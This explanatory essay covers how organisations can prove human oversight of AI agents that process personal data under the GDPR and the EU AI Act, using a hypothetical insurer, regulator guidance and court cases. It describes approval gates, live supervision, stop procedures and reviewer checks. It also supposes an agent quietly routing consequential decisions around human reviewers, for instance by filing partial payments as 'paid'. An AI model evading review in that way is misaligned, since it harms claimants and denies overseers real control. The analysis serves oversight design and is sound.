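# Proving human oversight of AI agents that handle personal data

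## AI agents, personal data and the duty to show compliance

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can look up a customer, correct the address on file, send a letter and pay a bill. Companies and public bodies now give agents this kind of work on records about real people. In the European Union, that work falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, which requires organisations to treat personal data properly and to be able to show that they do. When clerks did the work by hand, the work itself produced some of this evidence, because somebody had opened the file and somebody had signed. An organisation that hands the same work to an agent will usually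 say that a person still oversees it, and a regulator (here, a data protection authority) may ask for proof.

### An agent at work on a customer's file

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI agent handles 10,000 customer requests a day. It reads incoming email, opens files, sends letters and makes payments. Each step it takes through a tool counts as one action, and it takes eight actions per request, or 80,000 a day. Of these requests, 500 end in a consequential decision, meaning one with legal or similarly significant effects on the person, such as the refusal of a large claim. About 200 involve health data, which is among the "special categories" that the GDPR protects more strictly, along with data on religion, ethnic origin and a few other matters. Some requests, such as a refused claim for an operation, belong to both groups, so between 500 and 700 requests a day fall into at least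 one.

For example, a customer emails an insurer a physiotherapist's invoice and asks for a refund. The insurer's staff long ago gave its AI agent the goal of settling refund requests under the policy terms. The agent reads the email, finds the customer's record, opens the policy, opens earlier claims for the same injury, checks the invoice against the tariff, enters a decision, pays €240 and sends a letter. Nobody wrote down those eight steps in that order beforehand. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, explains in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that the language model's distinctive role in such a system is to break the task into subtasks, each of which the agent then carries out with a tool. Developers can fix the whole sequence in code or let the model choose each step based on the result of the last one.

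The agent's access depends on which tools it may call, which databases it may open and which login details it may use. An agent that works under a claims handler's account can open whatever the handler can open, including files that have nothing to do with the invoice. But many current agents let the organisation restrict them to specific internal information for a given task, or make them ask permission before they open certain personal data, according to *Data protection and privacy risks* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

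A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so developers give agents a separate memory. Short-term memory holds what has happened so far in the current task, and long-term memory carries facts across tasks. If the insurer's agent stores the physiotherapy case as a useful precedent, that customer's health data may turn up weeks later while the agent is working on someone else's claim. The AEPD tells controllers to ask whether the agent needs past customers' personal data at all for that purpose. It also counts logs, the records of events that the system writes automatically, as memory. Logs help a controller trace what happened, but they also accumulate personal data.

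Two features of AI agents make them harder to oversee than older software. First, their errors compound. The AEPD describes an agent that sends a badly written query to a database, gets back an incomplete record, treats it as complete and carries out the wrong tasks as a result. Second, an agent may behave differently each time it runs unless the organisation tightly controls its sources, tools and memory. A delayed reply from one tool can change the whole plan, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave later than it would be for a conventional program.

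### Before, during or after the action

"Human oversight" covers at least three arrangements, and they differ in when the person comes in.

Under prior approval, a person must agree before the agent's action or decision takes effect. The ICO's example is an agent that may buy things up to a certain amount and must ask permission above it. The insurer could hold every payment over €1,000 until a claims handler releases it. The AEPD suggests approval points for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also suggests them for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its scope of work. The list looks sensible, but it covers the everyday work of an agent that sends letters and makes payments. If each of the insurer's requests ends in a letter, staff would have to approve 10,000 letters a day.

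Live supervision means that a person watches the running system and can step in, but does not approve each action. The ICO notes that many agents already allow this, for instance by letting a person follow the agent as it moves through a web browser or read its running description of what it is doing. At the insurer, an operator might watch a screen of outgoing payments and halt the agent when twenty refunds go to the same bank account within an hour. She cannot follow each action, because 80,000 spread over twenty-four hours come to nearly one a second. She watches totals and alerts instead, and depends on whoever chose them. The ICO doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents in practice, and says they may have to rely on other agents to supervise.

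In after-the-fact review, a person checks the agent's completed actions, usually a sample of them. A reviewer at the insurer could open 100 of yesterday's 10,000 requests and check each from the email to the letter. She can read carefully more easily because she can see the whole case and nobody is waiting for her answer. Over time, the insurer can use her findings to estimate how often its agent makes mistakes. However, she cannot undo every mistake she finds. If the agent posted a customer's diagnosis to an old address, she will discover this after the letter has gone.

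An organisation can combine these arrangements within a single request. For example, staff might approve the large payments, monitor the traffic and check a sample of the letters. The AEPD treats the agent's degree of autonomy as a design choice that the organisation must make for each use of personal data, and expects it to justify the choice with evidence and document it. The options range from an agent that only proposes actions to one that acts while a person observes. The AEPD also expects the supervisor to have the authority to alter the outcome, training, freedom from pressure, the relevant information about the case and enough time for each decision. Most of these are working conditions, so an organisation chart shows few of them.

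### Who answers for the agent

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a duty, pay a fine or be a party to proceedings. The ICO writes that agents are not legal entities and should not be considered as such, "even if organisations using agentic AI may seek to blame it for errors". Under the GDPR, responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, which in the worked example is the insurer.

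The AEPD gives the example of an agent that arranges an employee's business trip, a job that an office assistant or outside travel agency used to do with the same data. The same questions about purpose, legal ground and necessity apply in each case. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, summarises the guidance as meaning that the agent may carry out the operations, but the processing remains legally attributable to the organisation that deploys it. According to the same post, the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems can bring serious security and data protection risks, for which the organisations deploying them remain fully accountable.

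Buying the agent from a supplier complicates matters, but the main responsibility stays with the insurer. A supplier that handles customers' data on the insurer's behalf is a processor and has its own duties, which a contract must set out. The insurer still has to choose the supplier carefully and know where the data go. If the supplier also used customers' emails to train its own models, it would be pursuing its own purpose, and the insurer would need to have found that out beforehand.

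Blame can also shift to the employee. The AEPD warns that when an agent fails, there is a temptation to hold the human supervisor responsible for a fault in the system's design or in how the organisation runs it. The claims handler who releases a wrong payment is accountable for her own work, within limits. But she did not choose the agent, set its permissions or decide that she should handle sixty cases an hour, and approving the payment does not transfer the controller's duties to her.

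### The duty to show it

Three provisions of the GDPR turn that responsibility into something a regulator can test.

Article 5(2), the accountability rule, requires the controller to comply with the basic principles of data protection and to be able to show that it does. Under these principles, the controller must use data lawfully, fairly and openly, and only for stated purposes. It must use no more data than necessary, keep the data accurate and secure, and store it no longer than needed. An insurer whose agent has never sent a letter to the wrong person may still be in breach if it cannot show how it keeps the data accurate and secure. Article 24 adds that the controller's measures must suit the nature of the processing and its risks. Since bringing in an agent changes at least the nature of the processing, the AEPD concludes that the controller has to go through its risk management again.

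Human oversight is not among the principles in Article 5, but Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. This gives the insurer a strong reason to say that a person took part in its 500 consequential decisions. For the other 9,500 requests, oversight is one of several measures a controller may choose to keep data accurate and secure. Once the insurer tells a regulator that it relies on human review for that purpose, though, it has to demonstrate that review too.

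Under Article 58(1), the regulator can carry out data protection audits, obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment, and order a controller or processor to provide any information the regulator requires for its tasks. Article 5(2) obliges the insurer to have evidence, and Article 58(1) allows the regulator to demand it. For example, the regulator might ask the insurer to list the consequential decisions of 3 March, name the person who reviewed each one, describe what was on the reviewer's screen, and state how many decisions each reviewer changed. These powers are wide, but the regulator's measures must be necessary and proportionate to the case.

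Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any use of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk to people. The controller must describe the planned processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to the people concerned and how it will address them. The duty always applies in some cases, including large-scale use of special-category data and systematic, extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to consequential decisions.

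Using an agent does not by itself trigger this duty. In the AEPD's view, it depends on the processing and the type of agent, and the same agent may need an assessment for one use but not for another. An agent that compiles a digest of trade news for staff is unlikely to need one. The GDPR gives no figure for "large scale", but the insurer would have a hard time arguing that it is exempt, with 200 health-related requests a day, or 73,000 a year, and 500 consequential decisions daily.

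An impact assessment is limited as evidence of oversight because it records what the insurer intended before launch. It may include a plan for a trained claims handler to examine every refusal, but it cannot show whether any handler did.

Some details of these provisions may change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR in *Digital rulebook* (2026). National regulators now publish their own lists of processing that needs an impact assessment. The Council's text would introduce a single EU-wide list of high-risk processing and common compliance templates, according to the Society for Computers & Law in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, as the Turkish law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin noted on 24 November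 in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### The AI Act and its later dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies alongside the GDPR and assigns duties by a different set of roles. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the two main roles as developers (providers) and users (deployers). More exactly, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. An insurer that buys its agent is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. Neither role affects the insurer's position as controller under the GDPR.

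The Act's heaviest duties apply to two kinds of high-risk system. Some belong to products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, from which the National Law Review highlights employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list also covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims handling. On the plain wording, the insurer's agent is therefore probably not high-risk as described, but it would become so if the insurer let it set premiums for health cover.

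Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act also requires logging. Those duties were to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The legislators said they did this because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to apply the rules were both running late. Systems already in service when the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a regulator who wants proof that people oversee an agent has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

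### A reviewer on paper

Suppose the regulator sends the insurer its question about 3 March. The insurer has a written procedure that requires a claims handler to review every consequential decision before it takes effect. It also has an impact assessment that describes the same review, a training certificate and a job description. Its system holds 500 approvals for that day. All came from one account between 16:40 and 17:00, an average of 2.4 seconds each, and none changed what the agent had proposed.

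The handler may have studied the files all afternoon and entered her conclusions together at the end, or she may have clicked through a list before going home. The agent may also have been right all 500 times. The insurer may believe the most favourable explanation, and may be correct, but nothing in its files supports one over another. The AEPD uses the term "security theatre" for measures that organisations pile up without evidence that they work, and a review procedure can become that without anyone intending it. The insurer had a reviewer but cannot show that anyone oversaw the agent. What evidence should it have been able to produce, and how much of that could a regulator reasonably have demanded?

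## The view that a person must decide each case that matters

On this view, the insurer's 500 approvals of 3 March do not prove human oversight, because nobody can tell from them whether a person decided anything. A person must approve every consequential decision in advance. The agent may collect documents, check them against the policy and propose an outcome, but a refusal takes effect only after a claims handler has examined the case and made up her own mind. The insurer must prove this for each decision. Showing that the agent is right 99 times out of 100 would not be enough, because it may have been wrong about the customer whose operation the insurer refused.

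The practical argument is that a person who checks a case before the decision can catch a mistake in time. Suppose the agent refuses a claim for knee surgery because someone typed €45,000 on the invoice instead of €4,500. After-the-fact review may find the mistake only once the customer has cancelled the operation, whereas a handler who sees the file beforehand can call the clinic. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, gives a similar example in which an algorithm takes an unusually high amount for a sign of fraud and a person sees a misplaced comma. In another case, the address field is empty because the customer's address is protected, which a person can find out by asking. On this view, algorithms work from general patterns, while a person can consider the circumstances of one case. The authority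 concedes that people also bring biases, and that these may sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm instead.

### The right in Article 22

The legal argument rests on Article 22 of the GDPR, which EU legislators may still reword. Paragraph 1 currently frames the restriction on solely automated decisions as a right of the person affected. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

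Paragraph 2 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under paragraph 4, these permitted decisions may be based on special-category data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases only with suitable safeguards.

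So Article 22 does not require the insurer to have a person review every refusal. It could argue that automatic decisions are necessary to perform its insurance contracts, and have a person reconsider any refusal that a customer complains about. But it would have to explain why work its staff did by hand for decades now has to be automated, and for claims involving health data it would probably need each customer's explicit consent. The insurer can avoid both difficulties by having a handler genuinely review each refusal, provided it can prove that this happened.

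The EU's data protection authorities set the standard for this in joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* contains the key passage. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also give an example that meets the standard, in which a system produces a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

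### A score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other clients how creditworthy people are. It uses certain characteristics of a person to calculate a score, the probability that she will, for instance, repay a loan. It assumes she will behave like other people with comparable characteristics.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, arose after a lender turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, about whom SCHUFA had supplied negative information. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which elements it had used or how it weighted them. It added that it only sent information to its clients, who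 made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Wiesbaden judges had noticed that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind its score, and the lender could not give one because SCHUFA had never told it the logic. The CJEU shared the concern and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the score were only a preparatory act, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It also took into account that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a bank's refusal, according to paragraph 48 of the judgment, which the barristers' chambers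 Cloisters quotes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating the score is an automated individual decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes such scoring as prohibited in principle when clients such as banks give it a determining role. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

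The insurer's agent is in the same position as SCHUFA, and the claims handler is in the same position as the bank. The insurer's argument that its staff take the decision is also the defence that SCHUFA used. If almost all of the agent's proposals to refuse end in refusal, the CJEU's reasoning suggests that the proposal is the decision, whoever signs the letter. The insurer would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), would have to give customers meaningful information about the logic involved, and would face the limits in Article 22(4) on health claims.

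An agent's file may influence the person who signs it even more than a score does. A score is a single number, and a bank clerk can see that it leaves a lot out. An agent hands over finished work, with a summary of the case, the clause that applies and a draft letter. It has also chosen which documents to open. If it overlooked a surgeon's second report, a handler who reads only the summary will not know the report exists.

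However, a court could limit SCHUFA to cases with three parties. The gap that worried the judges arose because the score and the refusal came from separate companies. The insurer both runs the agent and employs the handler, and can be held responsible for both. The argument would then depend on the "token gesture" passage, which comes from guidelines, and these do not bind courts as a CJEU judgment does.

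It is also unclear what "draws strongly" means when the agent is usually right. A handler who studies every file and agrees with 490 proposals out of 500 has the same agreement rate as one who clicks through 490 and changes ten at random. If the agreement rate were the test, all of an accurate agent's recommendations would count as automated decisions. The better test is what the handler did before she agreed, so people who hold this view want a record of her examination as well as her approval.

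French institutions have applied SCHUFA directly to agents. On 20 July 2026, the AI and Digital Council (CIANum), an advisory body, and the CNIL, the French data protection authority, published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. They write that having a person at the end of the process does not necessarily take a decision out of Article 22. They cite SCHUFA for the rule that human intervention must be real and influence the final decision, so purely formal validation is not enough. This goes further than the CJEU's judgment, which was about the weight that others give to a score. The requirement of actual influence comes from the 2018 guidelines. The conclusion is probably still right.

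### Uber's two reviewers

Unlike SCHUFA, Uber had reviewers of its own to defend, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what they had done.

Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers on suspicion of fraud, so they could no longer work on the platform. Its software had flagged suspicious patterns. Uber said that a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two members had to agree before it deactivated an account. The district court accepted this as sufficient human involvement in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers to hear their side.

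Uber's written procedure was stronger than the insurer's because it required two people to agree. Uber lost because it could not say who those people were or what they had considered. The appeal court did not find that they had been careless. Hearing the driver also matters, because a reviewer who looks only at the data that raised the suspicion will tend to confirm it, and the driver may be the only person who can explain the pattern.

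On the same day, the court ruled in a case that drivers had brought against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers' case was more about getting an explanation of how Ola profiled them than about human reviewers. The court treated Ola's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions that the company had to explain. An insurer whose agent attaches a fraud score to each claim should expect to be asked how it profiles claimants, even if a handler makes the final decision on payment.

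### What a reviewer needs

The Spanish and Dutch authorities have both broken "authority and competence" down into conditions that an auditor can check. This is necessary because, according to the EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

The person must first have the authority to change the decision. The AEPD describes a prison officer who handles an inmate's application for parole. The file contains an algorithm's prediction of reoffending, but the officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so his presence adds no human control. A person can also lack that authority for practical reasons. In a Dutch example, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown her how to correct the system. At the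 insurer, a handler whose screen offers only "approve" and "return to queue" is in much the same position.

Reviewers' training has to fit the decision. If a system makes a medical diagnosis, the AEPD wants a professional in that specialty to be able to dispute it. By the same logic, an expert in car claims should not approve decisions to refuse operations. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that reviewers should understand the algorithm, including which inputs matter most, how often the system is wrong and when its output is likely to be wrong. If one person cannot master both the subject and the technology, a team can do the job.

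Independence is harder to document. According to the AEPD, an organisation that has invested heavily in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many outcomes they can dispute, or penalise them for disputing any. In Poland, a handbook told staff at public employment offices that the system recorded every change they made. According to the Dutch draft, these staff feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm. Another Dutch example resembles the insurer's case. An intermediary that assesses claims for insurers instructs both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even if a qualified reviewer with ample time checked every refusal, the process would still be rigged. A regulator that looks only at the record of each decision would miss this, so it would also need to see the reviewers' targets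 and instructions.

Even a free and competent reviewer may defer to the machine out of habit. The AEPD therefore wants organisations to check continuously whether reviewers are diligent, and in some cases to have more than one person supervise. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's outcome, as a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests planting misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice (seeded errors), and asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, then comparing the two. However, staff who feel watched may become less willing to question the algorithm, so how an organisation measures overrides can reduce their number.

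The AEPD wants reviewers to have more information than the system had. They should see the person's data and know how the organisation collected them, what context the system ignored and what its limits are. They should also be able to add any other information the case requires. The order of the information matters too. Someone who first reads "potential fraudster" will judge the rest of the file in that light, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This is a reason for the insurer's screen to show the customer's email and the surgeon's letter before the agent's proposal.

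Finally, reviewers need enough time. The AEPD calculates that someone deciding on 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. If a system refuses to let a passenger board a flight, a correction an hour later is of little use. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the case, but it warns that daily quotas can leave reviewers without enough time.

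The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after a consultation that drew responses from public bodies, companies, trade associations and academics. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the guidance as requiring manageable workloads, real authority to override, documented policies, training and continuous monitoring, including of override rates. But in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens itself presents the text as practical help and says it does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly. The consultation draft stated that it was not a checklist. A regulator could hardly fine the insurer for failing to plant errors in its handlers' work, but it can ask how the insurer knows that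 its handlers are paying attention, and the guidance shows that workable answers exist.

### The record of one refusal

To apply this to the refused knee operation, suppose the insurer can show the following. A handler qualified in health claims opened the case at 10:42. Her screen showed the customer's email, the invoice, the surgeon's letter and the policy, and she opened all four. The agent's proposal to refuse appeared only after she had noted a provisional view. She could pay in full, pay in part, ask for further documents, pass the case to a medical adviser or refuse. She rang the clinic, refused at 10:51 and wrote two sentences on why the policy excludes this operation.

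A regulator can learn from that record who reviewed the case, what she saw, how long she had and what she could have changed. Each of these details rules out a particular kind of sham. Uber failed to supply its reviewers' identities and qualifications. If the insurer knows which documents she opened, it can answer the charge that she merely adopted the agent's summary. The recorded nine minutes distinguish her from the colleague who needed 2.4 seconds, and the list of options shows that she could have paid the claim. Not every regulator asks for her two-sentence explanation, but it may be the best evidence, because somebody who has not looked at a file has trouble explaining it. The explanation loses that value if the agent drafts it and she only accepts it.

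The nine minutes may include a break, and the handler may not have read every document she opened. The record also cannot show that her decision was correct. Still, it would be much better evidence than a list of approvals, and the claims software could produce most of it without extra work for her.

The Dutch Tax Administration was missing such records for automated tools that it uses to select taxpayers for closer inspection. In March 2025 the data protection authority asked for information about these tools, and the reply covered more than 100. In the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter of 8 August, the authority noted that human intervention did not take place in all cases, or that the Tax Administration did not know whether it did. For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria were based on general experience or their basis was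 undocumented. The authority urgently requested a plan for testing all the tools by 1 December.

The finance ministry's internal note *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025) summarizes the authority's finding that the available information was not enough to establish whether the Tax Administration complied with Article 22. Inspectors may well have examined many of the selected taxpayers with care, but the Tax Administration could not show it.

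### Eight reviewers or 107

The usual objection to having a person decide each case that matters is that it costs too much. For the insurer, whether the cost is too high depends almost entirely on which cases count as mattering.

If handlers review the 500 consequential decisions at six minutes each, they need 50 hours a day. A reviewer who spends 6.25 hours a day on cases gets through about 62, so the insurer needs eight reviewers. If the insurer also wants a person to approve everything that involves health data, the number of cases rises to at most 700, which takes up to 70 hours and about eleven reviewers.

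If a person has to approve each of the agent's 80,000 daily actions, even 30 seconds apiece adds up to 667 hours a day, or about 107 reviewers. Each of them would approve about 750 actions a day, most as trivial as opening a policy document, and few people could give the 600th the attention they gave the first. The money would be badly spent, too. Handling all 10,000 requests by hand, at six minutes each, would take 1,000 hours a day and occupy 160 people. The insurer would keep two thirds of that workforce just to approve actions, compared with a twentieth if people approved only the consequential decisions.

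Eight reviewers is a bare minimum, however. If one is ill, the other seven have five and a quarter minutes per case. If a storm doubles the number of refused claims, all eight have three minutes per case, unless the insurer makes customers wait longer for decisions on their operations and roofs. Six minutes may also be too short. A reviewer handling a disputed operation with forty pages of medical records would have nine seconds a page. At fifteen minutes a case, the insurer would need twenty reviewers. A regulator should therefore ask how long reviewers actually spent on the difficult cases and on the busiest days, because the average in the staffing plan is a poor guide to either.

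### Deciding which cases matter

People who hold this view respond to the figure of 107 by saying that nobody needs to approve 80,000 actions, because only consequential decisions need a person. The law supports them, since Article 22 covers only such decisions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the Tax Administration in a footnote that the law does not always require meaningful human intervention beforehand, in particular when the eventual decision has no legal or other significant effects.

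The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had already drawn a similar line in its advice on risk selection. It accepted that public bodies may automatically select people for closer inspection without a specific law, if they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then assesses the case meaningfully. A written answer to the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025) specifies that any consequences for the person may arise only after that assessment. By analogy, the insurer's agent could flag a claim as suspicious, provided that nothing happens to the customer until a handler has assessed it. A flag that also freezes the payment for three weeks would not meet this condition, because the freeze affects the customer before the handler's assessment.

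CIANum reaches a similar result in its French note by looking at the agent's tools. It suggests ranking the actions an agent can take in each connected service by risk, depending on whether the agent reads, changes or deletes data or sends them outside, and whether the data are financial or medical. Where the risk is high enough, a person would have to approve the action before the agent carries it out. In the summary, CIANum describes an obligation to have humans validate the most critical decisions, but in the body it says only that such a requirement is possible. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out that the note is not binding. The note is also mainly about people who use an agent for their own affairs and could choose which actions need their approval. The insurer's customers have no such choice, which strengthens the case for approval by a qualified handler.

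The French ranking would cover some cases that a rule limited to decisions misses. For example, sending a customer's diagnosis to an old address is a serious breach of her privacy but not a decision about her in the sense of Article 22. If the insurer extended approval to every letter with medical content, it would need more than its eight reviewers but far fewer than 107.

The weak point in the reply is that somebody has to separate the 500 consequential decisions from the other 9,500 requests, and at the insurer that is likely to be the agent. The agent might pay €1,500 on a €4,000 claim and file the request under "paid", or keep asking a sick customer for one more document until she gives up. No handler would see either case, because neither looks like a refusal. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, a classification that determines whether a person ever looks at the claim comes close to being a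 decision itself.

The insurer can reduce the problem with fixed rules that the agent cannot change, such as a rule that every claim paid at less than 80 per cent goes to a handler. It can also have a handler check a random 100 of the 9,500 each day for consequential decisions that should have gone to a handler. At six minutes each, these checks would take ten hours a day and require fewer than two extra reviewers. A regulator that accepts prior approval as proof of oversight should ask for the sorting rule and the results of those checks along with the 500 records. Otherwise the insurer could improve its evidence by sending fewer cases to its handlers.

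## The view that people should supervise the system and be able to stop it

The eight handlers who approve the insurer's 500 consequential decisions never see the other 9,500 requests, and each sees only her own share of the 500. People who favour supervision would rather have someone watch the agent's work as a whole, check a sample of it afterwards and halt the agent when something goes wrong. They ask for proof about the system more than about any single case. The insurer would have to show that a competent person was watching and could have stopped the agent, and that she notices errors when there are any.

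Suppose a software update makes the agent misread the treatment date on invoices from one chain of clinics, so that operations seem to predate the patients' policies. The agent proposes to refuse 40 valid claims that day. Each of the eight handlers gets about five of them among some 62 files. Every proposal cites a real clause, so a handler will notice the wrong date only if she opens the invoice, and she may then take it for an isolated error. A supervisor whose screen counts refusals by clinic sees the chain's refusals rise from two a day to 40 and can pause its claims that morning. The example favours supervision because the mistake repeats. If the agent misreads a single invoice, the count barely changes, and only a person who opens that file can find the error.

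### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

EU legislators chose the supervisory approach in Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. The insurer's agent probably falls outside it, though EU law leaves room for doubt. Even so, the article describes an overseer's work in enough detail to serve as a model elsewhere. Under the current text, reproduced with the July 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures in, specify them for the deployer to put in place, or both.

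Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it, and so detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
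- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A regulator could test the last two at the insurer's office by asking an operator to reverse a refusal and press the stop button. The first three concern what a person knows and how they think. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), nobody has yet set clear standards for when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough or recognises their own bias, and testing for either will be complex.

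Halting an agent in a safe state is harder than switching off a machine. The insurer's agent takes eight steps per request. If the insurer cuts it off between steps, some customers will have a refusal on file but no letter, and others will have a payment that nobody can match to a decision. A safer procedure would let the agent finish the requests it has begun, give it no new ones and list whatever remains open. If the payments are wrong, the insurer would have to freeze them at once and sort out the unfinished files by hand.

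The Spanish AI supervision agency's non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation alongside a business continuity plan. A full stop creates a backlog within hours, because handling all 10,000 requests by hand would take 160 people whom the insurer no longer employs. An operator who knows this will hesitate to stop everything, but will find it easier to act if she can also stop one part of the work, such as payments or claims from a single clinic.

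### The people the deployer appoints

Under Article 26(2) (European Commission, *Article 26*), deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", though they remain free to organise their own staff. They must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to consider that it may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. A deployer can hardly meet this duty to suspend use if its operator needs several approvals first.

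Financial institutions that already have to follow internal governance rules under EU financial services law fulfil the monitoring duty by following those rules. An insurer whose agent priced health cover could probably rely on this, but it would still have to appoint competent people under Article 26(2). In August 2025, the EU authority for insurance and occupational pensions also published an opinion on what it expects of insurers that use AI under existing insurance law, including on human oversight and record-keeping (EIOPA, 2025). An insurer may therefore already have some of the evidence a data protection authority asks for in a file kept for its insurance supervisor.

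*Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, stresses that deployers control conditions no provider can build in, such as how much time reviewers have and how the organisation measures productivity. It also recommends that buyers settle who has the authority to pause the system and how quickly that person can do so. If work arrives evenly around the clock, the insurer's agent completes about seven requests a minute. An operator who needs four minutes to understand an alert and halt the agent lets about 28 more requests through. If nobody with the authority to stop it works at night, a fault that begins at 22:00 can affect more than 3,300 requests by 06:00.

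### A gate and a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares an approver to a gate and a supervisor to a switch. The process can't produce a decision without the approver, but under a supervisor it runs by default, and she can prevent, change or override the result. Both may look at the same screen, but if they do nothing, a payment the supervisor had thirty seconds to veto goes out, while a payment the approver had to release waits.

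Baum and Laux use this distinction to compare two provisions. As worded, Article 22 GDPR depends on whether a person took part in the decision, so a handler who clicks "approve" 500 times may appear to satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared for the role who can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that a well-run supervisory arrangement may protect people better than an approver who approves decisions without scrutiny.

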